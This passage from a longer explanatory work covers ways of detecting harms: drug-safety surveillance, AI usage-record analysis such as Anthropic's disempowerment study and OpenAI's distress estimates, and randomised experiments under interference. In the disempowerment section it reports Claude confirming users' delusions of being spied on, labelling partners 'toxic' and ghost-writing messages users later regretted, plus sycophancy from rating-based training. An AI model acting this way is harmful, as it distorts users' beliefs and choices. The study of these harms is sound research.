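These changes would produce more reports about more systems, but each report would still concern an incident that somebody had noticed. Detecting harms that nobody notices individually requires analysing the reports together or using evidence other than reports, and drug regulators have spent sixty years learning to do both.

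### Thalidomide and the proportional reporting ratio

A medicine can injure people even if the factory makes every tablet correctly and every patient follows the instructions. The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It damaged embryos, and roughly 10,000 children were born with severe malformations, typically shortened or missing limbs.

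Two doctors independently linked thalidomide to birth abnormalities in 1961. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, warned the manufacturer in November, and it withdrew the drug in West Germany within weeks. William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, wrote to *The Lancet* that almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide in pregnancy had multiple severe abnormalities. He put the usual rate of abnormalities at about 1.5%.

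Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964 so that doctors could report suspected side effects to a central office. Such schemes soon gather far more reports than anyone can read with care, and they have an awkward gap. They count injuries but not the people who took the drug safely, so nobody can calculate a rate of injury from the reports alone. The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR), which Evans, Waller and Davis described in 2001, avoids the problem by comparing drugs with each other. It asks whether an injury makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than for all the others. For example:

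| | Reports of liver damage | Reports of anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver damage accounts for 20/200 = 10% of the reports for the new drug and 1,000/100,000 = 1% of the reports for the others, so the PRR is 10. Evans and colleagues treated a combination as worth investigating if the PRR was at least 2, there were at least three cases, and a standard statistical test suggested that chance was an unlikely explanation. They applied these criteria to 15 newly marketed drugs and got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were already known side effects, 13% were probably due to the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed further investigation.

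The first figure shows that the method finds real side effects, but a PRR does not measure risk. Suppose the new drug also causes a harmless rash, and doctors send in 800 reports of it. Liver damage then makes up 20 of 1,000 reports, or 2%, and the PRR falls from 10 to 2, although the drug is just as dangerous to the liver as before.

Regulators could calculate the same ratio for AI products, for instance to see whether reports about one chatbot mention self-harm unusually often. They would need many thousands of reports in standard categories, but the AI Incident Database had just over 1,200 incidents of all kinds in late 2025. Without the standards that Matias and Zhang ask for, a high ratio might only mean that one company describes its incidents differently.

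### Vioxx and common diseases

Merck started selling Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, in 1999. An early trial found several times as many heart attacks among people taking Vioxx as among people taking naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so Merck could argue that naproxen was protecting the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial of whether it prevented growths in the bowel. In that trial, patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes and similar events at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients per year, compared with 0.78 on the placebo.

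Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. That is around ten times the number of children thalidomide injured worldwide, but doctors would have found the harm from Vioxx much harder to notice.

A doctor with 50 patients like those in the trial would expect 0.39 of these events a year without Vioxx and 0.75 with it. The doctor would see at least one event in about one year out of three without the drug and one out of two with it. No doctor could tell these rates apart from memory, and each patient who had a heart attack would probably also have been old, overweight or a smoker. By contrast, limb defects like those caused by thalidomide normally affect fewer than one baby in 100,000. An obstetrician who delivers 200 babies a year would expect to wait at least 500 years to see one. The chance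 of seeing two in the same year is about two in a million, so two cases are enough to make a doctor suspicious.

The PRR can't make up for this, because it depends on doctors suspecting the drug, and they rarely report a heart attack that they blame on smoking. Most cases go unreported even when the injury is less common. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that the typical reporting system missed 94% of side effects.

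Vioxx also shows how strict the draft European test of causation is. On the trial's figures, the drug caused 0.72 of every 1.50 events, or 48%, so it was slightly less likely than not to have caused any particular patient's heart attack.

Case reports suit injuries that are rare, distinctive and quick to follow their cause. Some harms from AI may be like this, such as an unusual delusion that begins during long conversations with a chatbot. Lost sleep, loneliness, debt and poor decisions are already common, so a small increase in them would be hard to detect from case reports, as the increase in heart attacks from Vioxx was. Detection can be slow even when an injury is distinctive, and thalidomide was on sale for four years.

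### Active surveillance

In 2007, Congress told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop relying only on what doctors chose to report. The result was Sentinel, first piloted as Mini-Sentinel, which uses the insurance claims and health records of many millions of patients. The insurers and health systems keep their own data in a shared format. The FDA sends them all the same program, and they run it and send back summary figures. Sentinel therefore counts a heart attack even if no one suspected a drug, and the records also show how many people took the drug without having a heart attack.

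Because new data keep arriving, analysts want to check them repeatedly, but frequent checking increases the risk of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will give at least one false alarm about 19% of the time if analysts apply it ten times as the data build up. *Sequential tests* use a stricter threshold to keep the overall risk at 5%. One common version compares c, the number of cases so far, with μ, the number expected if the drug were harmless. When c is larger than μ, it calculates

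L = c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

and raises an alarm if L passes a threshold. The threshold is about 3.8 if the analysts plan to stop once they would have expected 50 cases.

Suppose the rates from the Vioxx trial applied exactly. After 1,540 patient-years, analysts would expect 12 cases and find 23. L would then be 23 × ln(23/12) − 11, or about 3.96, enough to raise the alarm. In principle, 1,540 patients taking the drug for a year would have been enough, and tens of millions of people took Vioxx. But insurance records arrive months late, some harms take a long time to develop, and people who take a drug differ from those who don't. The calculation also requires knowing μ, and for that analysts need a comparison group of similar people, which is the counterfactual problem again.

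The anticoagulant dabigatran shows how much the comparison matters. Soon after it went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. But doctors may have been quicker to report bleeding with a new drug than with warfarin, an older drug whose dangers were familiar. Mini-Sentinel counted bleeding in new users of both drugs and found it less common with dabigatran, but adjusted little for differences between the patients. A later FDA study of about 134,000 older people did adjust for them, and found that dabigatran caused less bleeding inside the skull than warfarin but about 28% more serious bleeding in the stomach and gut. The case reports had greatly exaggerated the danger, and the Mini-Sentinel analysis had understated it.

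Sentinel depends on records that health systems already produce. Prescriptions show who took which drug and when, and hospital bills show what happened to those patients. Nobody keeps comparable records for AI products. AI companies know who used an assistant and what they asked it, but seldom know what happened to those users afterward. Hospitals, banks and schools might know, but they have no record of who used the assistant.

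## Analysis of usage records

The conversations AI companies store include those of people who don't suspect any harm and would never report it. There are far too many for staff to read, and many are very private. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages sent to ChatGPT. Companies have therefore begun using AI models to read the conversations and show staff only the totals.

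### How Clio summarises conversations

The best-documented tool of this kind is Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), which Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has since renamed Anthropic Insights. A model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out anything private. Software then turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm groups the embeddings into *clusters* around central points. Another model reads a sample of answers from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary for it.

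Analysts see the titles, summaries and sizes of the clusters but not the conversations. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Another model then removes summaries that still contain private information, including anything that would identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people. When the researchers checked the output from 5,000 conversations, they found no private information.

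Clio put 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company could afford to repeat the analysis every week.

Clio can find patterns that no single conversation would reveal. Anthropic's staff used it to uncover a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines. Thousands of similar requests for web copy from coordinated accounts are suspicious, even if each request is ordinary. Unlike hazard analysis, Clio doesn't require analysts to name a loss beforehand. But they still have to choose what to ask about each conversation, and asking about its topic won't show whether the advice was good.

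Clusters are a poor way to count harms. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters. The instructions to the summarising model also favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour, so the model may describe simple agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". If the model is asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong in all of them. Anthropic recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to measure how common a behaviour is, and using clusters to understand what each category contains.

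### The disempowerment study

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) combined the two methods to study 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the study mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, the potential for a conversation to move a person in one of these directions.

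They distinguished three kinds. The rates for severe cases come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Kind of potential | What it means | A severe case | Severe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant could lead the user to false beliefs | It confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgement distortion | The user delegates moral judgements to the assistant | The user systematically relies on it to decide what is right | 1 in 2,100 |
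| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values | The user does so for many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as most requests for technical help. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Mild cases were much more common than severe ones, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind of disempowerment.

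The risk was concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, as did roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use. A company that monitored only the overall average could therefore miss a large change in the riskiest conversations.

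In some of the conversations described in the cluster summaries, Claude told users that technical glitches or coincidences proved someone was spying on them. In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote complete romantic messages and advised how many hours to wait before sending them. The users had usually asked for this kind of help and accepted it with little resistance.

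Confirming a delusion would be a fault under most companies' standards, and a tester could recognise it in one conversation. Action distortion is closer to a within-specification harm, because an assistant that drafts a message on request is working as intended, and any harm depends on how much of their life the user delegates to it.

The researchers also looked for signs that potential disempowerment had become actual. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users showed signs of having acted against their values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never tell the assistant. But a model inferred the harm from one transcript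 at a time, and nobody interviewed the users to check.

### The rise during 2025 and users' approval

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, but the increase built up over several months, so the release alone is unlikely to explain it. People also discussed high-risk topics more often over the year, but the share rose within those topics too.

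A change in which conversations people rate could produce the same trend. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 400 complaints about basic mistakes and 30 other conversations that show disempowerment potential, a share of 3%. If a better model reduces the complaints to 100, the share rises to 30 out of 700, or 4.3%, although the number of these conversations hasn't changed. Sharma and colleagues could not rule out this explanation, and they do not attribute the rise to any particular model.

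Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and this held for all three kinds of harm. The thumbs-up rate fell below average when there were signs that the user had then made a judgement or taken an action that did not fit their values. It stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they hadn't noticed anything wrong. Ratings are therefore least informative about the harms that users are least able to see. This also makes it dangerous to train on ratings, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update.

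This comparison does not prove that users prefer being disempowered. They rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. Someone who asks for a finished message will often be pleased to get one.

The researchers therefore ran a more direct test on a *preference model*, which predicts which answers people will prefer and supplies a reward signal in training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. They selected the answers scored highest by a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The share of disempowering answers barely changed as they selected more strongly for high scores. On these prompts, the preference model did little to encourage or correct the problem.

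### Why rare harms are hard to count

Even a very accurate classifier makes many false accusations when the thing it is looking for is rare. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,300 is truly severe, and that a classifier flags 90% of the severe ones (its *sensitivity*) and correctly leaves alone 99.9% of the others (its *specificity*). In a million conversations:

| | Severe | Not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
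| Flagged | 692 | 999 | 1,691 |
| Not flagged | 77 | 998,232 | 998,309 |
| Total | 769 | 999,231 | 1,000,000 |

Only 41% of the flagged conversations are severe. An analyst who used the flagged share as the rate of severe conversations would report 1 in 590, more than twice the true rate.

The analyst can correct for this if the classifier's error rates are known:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

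Here that gives (0.001691 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.00077, or 1 in 1,300 again. But the correction is very sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 0.2% but the analyst assumes 0.1%, the classifier flags about 2,690 conversations and the corrected rate comes out at 1 in 530 instead of 1 in 1,300. To tell the two false-alarm rates apart, people would have to label many thousands of harmless conversations, since a sample of 1,000 would contain only one or two false alarms.

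The published checks on the Claude study are not this precise. When people rated the same conversations, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of theirs, so a moderate case rated severe would count as a success. Anthropic's summary gives a rate of about 1 in 245 for moderate reality distortion potential, or roughly 4,100 conversations in a million. If the model wrongly rated a tenth of those as severe, it would add about 400 cases to the 769. The initial filter erred in the other direction by discarding just over a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. Sharma and colleagues say that their method gives a broad picture rather than a precise measurement.

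Measuring a change is easier than measuring a level. If the number of severe conversations in the example doubled, the classifier would flag about 2,380 instead of 1,690. Because of false alarms, the total would rise by only 41% rather than 100%, but that is still far more than the 40 or so conversations by which chance would typically move it. This works only if the classifier's error rates stay the same, so a company that replaces its classifier should run the old and new ones together for a while. A CUSUM needs a fixed reference mean for the same reason.

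### OpenAI's estimates of distress

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indications of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

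These figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because OpenAI counted users per week and Sharma and colleagues counted conversations. If someone mentions suicide in one of their 20 conversations in a week, the first method counts one affected user and the second counts one affected conversation out of 20. The measures also differ, since OpenAI looked for distress in the user, whereas the disempowerment ratings concern what the conversation might do to the user. The closest figure in the Claude study is for severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, which appeared in about 1 conversation in 300.

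The estimates do not show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. People had psychosis and suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed, and a service with hundreds of millions of users will inevitably include many such people. Showing that ChatGPT increased their number would require estimating how many there would have been without it.

The records are more useful for checking how the assistant responds. OpenAI estimated that, in difficult conversations about mental health, an update to GPT-5 reduced the rate of responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65%. However, the clinicians who helped to assess the model agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable, so the results of a classifier trained to apply such a standard are at least as uncertain.

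In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and described new tests that simulate long conversations, but gave no new distress rates. OpenAI had already warned that future measurements might not be comparable with the first ones, because its definitions and tools would change. Until the company publishes repeated estimates made in the same way, outsiders can't tell whether the problem is growing.

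### Harm that builds up across conversations

All of these rates use a single conversation, message or week as the unit of assessment. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that safety assessments tend to overlook harms that depend on a longer history. They call this *trajectory neglect* and attribute it to a focus on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents.

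In one example, a person repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress and offers a plausible interpretation without breaking any rule, so a reviewer who read the replies one by one could approve them all. Over many sessions, though, the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts and offers more of them, and the person may find it harder to consider others.

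Adding up the ratings of single replies can miss harm from the conversation as a whole, because the effect of a reply depends on what came before it. A request for personal information is more persuasive once the user trusts the assistant, and details that reveal little separately may reveal a lot together. Social media companies have a similar problem, since every post in a feed can be acceptable while the feed as a whole shows a very narrow range of views.

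Single transcripts also don't show how a harm is distributed across users. Suppose that 1 conversation in 50 is mildly disempowering and that each user has 100 conversations a year, so that users average two such conversations each. If these were spread at random, only about one user in 29,000 would have ten or more. But the overall rate would be the same if a fifth of users had ten each and everyone else had none. The second case seems much more worrying, and a random sample of unlinked conversations cannot distinguish it from the first.

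Some accounts of serious harm follow this pattern. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to families who describe weeks of growing reliance, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, but rarely a single catastrophic reply. These are journalists' reports of extreme cases, so they don't show how often this happens or how much the chatbot contributed. Anthropic has acknowledged that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that emerge over time.

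However, repeated use is not evidence of harm. Li and colleagues present their example as a possibility to investigate and note that repetition can help people learn or give them useful support. Someone who practises Spanish with a chatbot every evening may be getting better at Spanish. Someone else may use a chatbot a lot because they are already lonely, and some studies have found that AI companions briefly reduce loneliness. An alarm triggered by hours of use would mostly flag enthusiastic users. Li and colleagues therefore want investigators to specify what would count as a bad outcome and then examine how it relates to AI use.

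### Linking records over time

To study outcomes, a company would have to link each person's conversations to one another and to information about that person's life. It might ask volunteers to let researchers follow their use for a year and to answer a short monthly questionnaire about their sleep, finances, friendships and recent decisions. In the original transcript, the woman from the earlier example who put her savings into her brother's restaurant would look like a satisfied user. The linked records would show that she approved of the advice in March and had lost her money by the following spring.

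Analysts could also check whether people's friendships weakened before or after they began to rely on the assistant. If the friendships weakened first, the assistant probably did not start the problem, although it might have made it worse. But something else could cause both changes, so timing alone can't establish cause. The people who agree to take part may also differ from those who refuse. Someone who depends heavily on a chatbot might be especially reluctant to have researchers watch, or might stop answering the questionnaires just as things got worse.

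Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction. It interviews Claude users for research, and its privacy notice for these interviews says it may combine participants' answers with aggregated summaries of their usage. It may also compare the answers of people who take part more than once to see how their views change.

Tracking people over time puts their privacy at risk. To follow people for a year, a company has to keep a connected history of their worries, illnesses and quarrels, some of which it would otherwise have deleted. That history could leak, or the company could use it for advertising. Li and colleagues warn that looking for harmful trajectories must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance. They recommend consent, collecting as little data as possible, limits on how long the company keeps it, and secure access.

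Even aggregated summaries carry some privacy risk. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed, using artificial medical conversations and a separate copy of Clio, that an outsider could sometimes extract a person's medical history from the published summaries. Anthropic considers such attacks possible but far too difficult in practice to be worth the effort.

### Access for outside researchers

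Apart from privacy, another problem is that the company holding the records usually chooses which questions to study, and it has little incentive to look for harms that would embarrass it. Anthropic did publish a summary of the unflattering disempowerment study, and two of the study's four authors worked there. But nobody outside the company could have started such a study without its help.

In 2026 Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude's usage records (Anthropic, 2026). The groups came from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations from April and May and shared only the aggregated results. Anthropic could review the groups' work for accuracy and for content that might compromise user privacy, reveal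 confidential information or help with misuse, but could not stop them from publishing findings it disliked.

The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks (those that affect others or are hard to undo) in more than half of the conversations, a higher share than earlier research had suggested. Users set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output before using it, unlike the people who sent its messages unchanged. In early results from Oxford, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Neither finding shows whether people were better off afterwards. METR is studying how much time coding agents save.

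Errors were hard to catch because the researchers could not read the conversations behind a category. Anthropic's own staff deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside groups instead practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's records, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories when Anthropic ran them on Claude's records. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions from the results because it suspected the wording had misled the model.

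A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and did not succeed. Anthropic has since made the aggregated data public and is considering whether to expand the programme, although the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time.

The pilot was still limited as a way of finding harms. Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, and it left out business customers. Each study also drew its own random sample of conversations, so no group could follow a person from one month to the next. Anthropic considers the separate samples a privacy protection and says it would have to reassess the risks if it ever allowed research that followed users over time.

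## Randomised experiments

Usage records show what people did with a system, but not what would have happened to them without it. A randomised experiment can supply this counterfactual. An A/B test randomly assigns users to get the new version (the *treatment*) or keep the old one (the *control*). If the groups are large, they start out nearly identical in age, health, loneliness and everything else, so a later difference too big to be chance must come from the treatment.

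An A/B test can detect a harm even if no component is broken and no user suspects anything, but only if experimenters measure the right outcome. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update measured little beyond whether people liked it. Experimenters also usually assume that treating one person does not affect anybody else, which is often untrue of systems that cause harm while operating within specification.

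### The average effect and the total treatment effect

Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, set out the problem in symbols. Let p be the share of users who get the treatment. μ_T(p) is the average outcome among treated users at that share, and μ_C(p) is the average among the controls. An A/B test estimates the *average treatment effect*:

τ(p) = μ_T(p) − μ_C(p)

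But a company deciding whether to launch a product needs the *total treatment effect*, the difference between everyone having it and no one having it:

TTE = μ_T(1) − μ_C(0)

The two are equal if each person's outcome depends only on that person's own treatment. *Interference* occurs when a person's outcome also depends on other people's treatment. The change that interference causes in the control group is the *spillover*, μ_C(p) − μ_C(0).

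Suppose a messaging app adds a feature that encourages people to chat late at night. People who have the feature lose four minutes of sleep a night. Messages from friends who have it reduce a person's sleep by up to six more minutes, in proportion to the share of friends who have it. If the company gives the feature to a random half of its users, treated users lose 4 + 3 = 7 minutes and controls lose 3, so the A/B test shows a loss of 4. Once everyone has the feature, everyone loses 10. The test misses 60% of the harm, and changing the share of users who get the feature would not help, because late messages reach both groups equally.

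Interference can also make a product look better than it is. Someone who uses AI to polish a job application may beat applicants who don't. But if every applicant uses it, the number of jobs stays the same, so a benefit that shows up clearly in an A/B test could disappear.

### Netflix's two links

Spang and colleagues first produced this second kind of error in a laboratory. Ten applications shared one network link, and each used either one connection or two. Those with two always got twice the throughput (data delivered per second) of those with one, regardless of how many applications were in each group. But when all ten used two connections, none got more throughput than when all ten used one. The share of data that had to be resent rose by 200%, and no A/B test detected this increase because it affected both groups.

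During the pandemic, Netflix capped the bitrate of its videos (the amount of data sent per second of video), and congestion fell on some networks. But when the researchers capped a random fraction of the traffic on a congested network, the capped sessions did slightly worse than the others.

To find out why, they used two very similar links between Netflix and one internet provider, both congested at peak hours. For five days they capped 95% of sessions on one link and 5% on the other, about 14 million sessions in all. This gave them an ordinary A/B test within each link. They could also approximate the total treatment effect by comparing the capped sessions on the first link with the uncapped sessions on the second.

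| Outcome | A/B tests within each link | Approximate total treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 5% lower | 12% higher |
| Minimum network delay | 5% and 12% higher | 24% lower |
| Wait before a video starts | No significant fall | 10% shorter |
| Video bitrate | Close to the total effect | 33% lower |

The A/B tests got the direction of the effect wrong for throughput and delay because capping reduced congestion for every session on the link, including uncapped ones. Uncapped sessions on the mostly capped link had 16% higher throughput than uncapped sessions on the other link. An A/B test within a link does not capture this improvement because both groups share it. Adding it to the A/B estimate of −5% gives 11%, close to the 12% the researchers measured directly.

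Before the experiment, interruptions to playback were already 20% more common on one link than on the other, although throughput and delay did not differ significantly. Only these two of Netflix's thousands of such links were suitable, so direct checks of this kind are rare. The size of the error is also a poor guide to how inaccurate A/B tests are when the outcome is sleep or loneliness.

### Designs that reduce the bias

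One remedy is to randomise whole *clusters* of people who affect each other, such as schools or towns. *A/B testing under Interference with Partial Network Information* (Shankar, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) shows why randomising individuals works badly. If half of all users get the treatment and someone has 20 friends, the chance that all 20 are treated is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so hardly anyone in the experiment experiences the conditions of a full launch.

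In the messaging example, suppose that 80% of each person's friends are in the same cluster, and that the company gives the feature to half the clusters. About 90% of a treated user's friends then have it, compared with 10% of a control user's. Treated users lose 4 + 5.4 = 9.4 minutes and controls lose 0.6, so the estimated loss is 8.8 minutes, much closer to the true 10. Randomising by cluster requires a bigger experiment, because people in the same cluster tend to have similar outcomes and each additional person therefore provides less information. The number of people needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the size of a cluster and c is the correlation between its members' outcomes. If the clusters are schools of 500 and the correlation is only 0.01, the experiment needs six times as many people.

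Shankar and colleagues offer an alternative for experiments that randomise individuals, which is to correct for interference afterwards. The correction requires, for each person, a list that includes everyone who might influence them. The list can contain extra names, so listing everyone who lives nearby might be enough. In its basic form, the method assumes that the influences add together.

A *switchback* experiment treats the whole system, or nearly all of it, during randomly chosen periods. Spang and colleagues imitated one by taking some days' data from the mostly capped link and other days' data from the mostly uncapped one, and got results very close to those of the paired links. A before-and-after comparison, with the change made between Thursday and Friday, gave biased results for throughput and two other measures, probably because people watch differently at weekends. The weakness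 of a switchback is *carryover*, in which the treatment still affects people after it stops. Spang and colleagues suggest periods of one day for networks, which would be far too short for a change in habits or friendships.

Companies can also detect interference by varying the share of users who are treated, as many already do when they launch a product in stages. Without interference, the control group's outcome should stay the same as the share grows. In the messaging example, controls lose 0.3 minutes when 5% of users have the feature and 5.7 minutes when 95% have it. The difference between the groups is 4 minutes at every stage, so the company can detect the problem only from the decline among controls. A change of season might also cause such a decline, but the company could rule that out by giving randomly chosen towns different shares at the same time.

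Finally, a company can keep a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group that stays off the system for months or years, so that slow effects have time to appear. But a holdout does not remove interference, because its members can still be affected by people who use the system. The Netflix test with 95% of sessions capped resembled a holdout in this respect and, like the 5% test, gave the wrong direction for the effect.

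### How many people an experiment needs

An experiment can also miss a harm because it is too small. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects an effect that exists. Suppose a harm affects a proportion r of people, and an experimenter wants 80% power to detect an increase of d, with a 5% false-alarm rate. The number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2r(1 − r)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

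where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the power. For a rise from 1.00% to 1.01%, r is 0.01 and d is 0.0001, so each group needs about 15.5 million people. On a service with 800 million users, that same rise would mean 80,000 more people harmed.

Because d is squared, larger effects are much easier to detect. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% takes about 160,000 people per group. With 500 per group, which would be a large academic trial, the rate would have to rise from 1% to roughly 3.7% to be detected.

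A company with 800 million users could in principle run a big enough test. If it gave a new version to 1% of them and used another 1% as controls, it would have a 52% chance of detecting the smallest of these rises. Using all the other users as controls would raise the chance to about 80%, but the company would then have to know the outcome for every user, which it does for clicks but almost never for depression or debt.

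A trial needs far fewer participants to detect a harm that shifts a measurement slightly for everyone. If participants' nightly sleep has a standard deviation of an hour, about 2,300 people per group are enough to detect an average loss of five minutes. A few thousand volunteers with sleep trackers could therefore reveal a harm that none of them would notice.

Interference reduces statistical power as well as causing bias. *The Power of A/B Testing under Interference* (Wilson and Uminsky, 2017) considers people who in effect receive the other group's treatment, for example because friends repost videos that only the treatment group was supposed to see. It proves that power falls as the number of such people grows. If a tenth of each group switches, the measured difference shrinks by a fifth, and the test needs about 24 million people per group instead of 15.5 million. A null result from a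 test with a lot of interference is therefore weak evidence that a product is safe.

### Effects visible only in a group

Twitter, now called X, kept one of the longest-running holdouts. When it introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on a feed that showed the newest posts first. By 2020 this group included nearly two million accounts active each day. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed, and measured how many people in each group saw posts by elected politicians. An *amplification* of 100% means the ranked feed doubled the audience.

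In six of the seven countries studied, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Germany showed no significant difference. For individual politicians, however, there was no significant association between party and amplification.

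Both findings can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Imagine two parties with two politicians each. On the unranked feed, each politician reaches 100 people, and both members of a party reach the same 100. Ranking raises each politician's audience to 150. In one party, both politicians still reach the same people, so the party's audience grows by 50% to 150. In the other, they reach two separate groups of 150, so the party's audience triples to 300. Every politician gained equally, so an investigator who checked them individually would see no bias.

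Huszár and colleagues warn that users in the holdout still saw posts that other users had found through ranking and then shared. This probably made the groups more alike, so the figures are likely underestimates. Twitter also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the treatment kept changing. The study measured what people saw but did not test whether it changed their opinions.

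Another experiment found that AI assistance improved individual stories but made them less diverse as a group. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some wrote unaided, some could ask GPT-4 for one starting idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories, at first without knowing which writers had been offered AI. Stories by writers offered up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (including how publishable they seemed) than unaided stories. The least creative writers gained the most.

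Doshi and Hauser then measured how closely each story resembled the average of the others in its group. Stories were more alike when writers could get ideas from AI. The increase equalled 10.7% of the full range of similarity scores among unaided stories when writers could get one idea, and 8.9% when they could get five. An A/B test that scored each story separately would have found the improvement but missed the increase in similarity. Comparing stories within each group revealed it because each group served as a small model of a world where everybody, or nobody, has the tool.

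That experiment covered only amateur writers, very short stories and one language model, so it did not test whether models from different companies would produce more variety. The loss of variety may also depend on how people use the tool. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026), 285 students used ChatGPT 3.5 to write a 1,000-word story. In one randomly assigned group, the AI did everything from the first idea to the final edit, and the student only approved or rejected the results. These stories were less varied than those of students who had worked on the idea and outline themselves, and they took about as long to write. All the students had written a story without AI the day before, so there was no randomised group without AI, and the model was already old. Still, the result suggests that a company that measured variety could reduce the harm without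 withdrawing the product.

### The 2020 Facebook experiments

The best-known experiments on feeds took place during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random sample of consenting users from the usual ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

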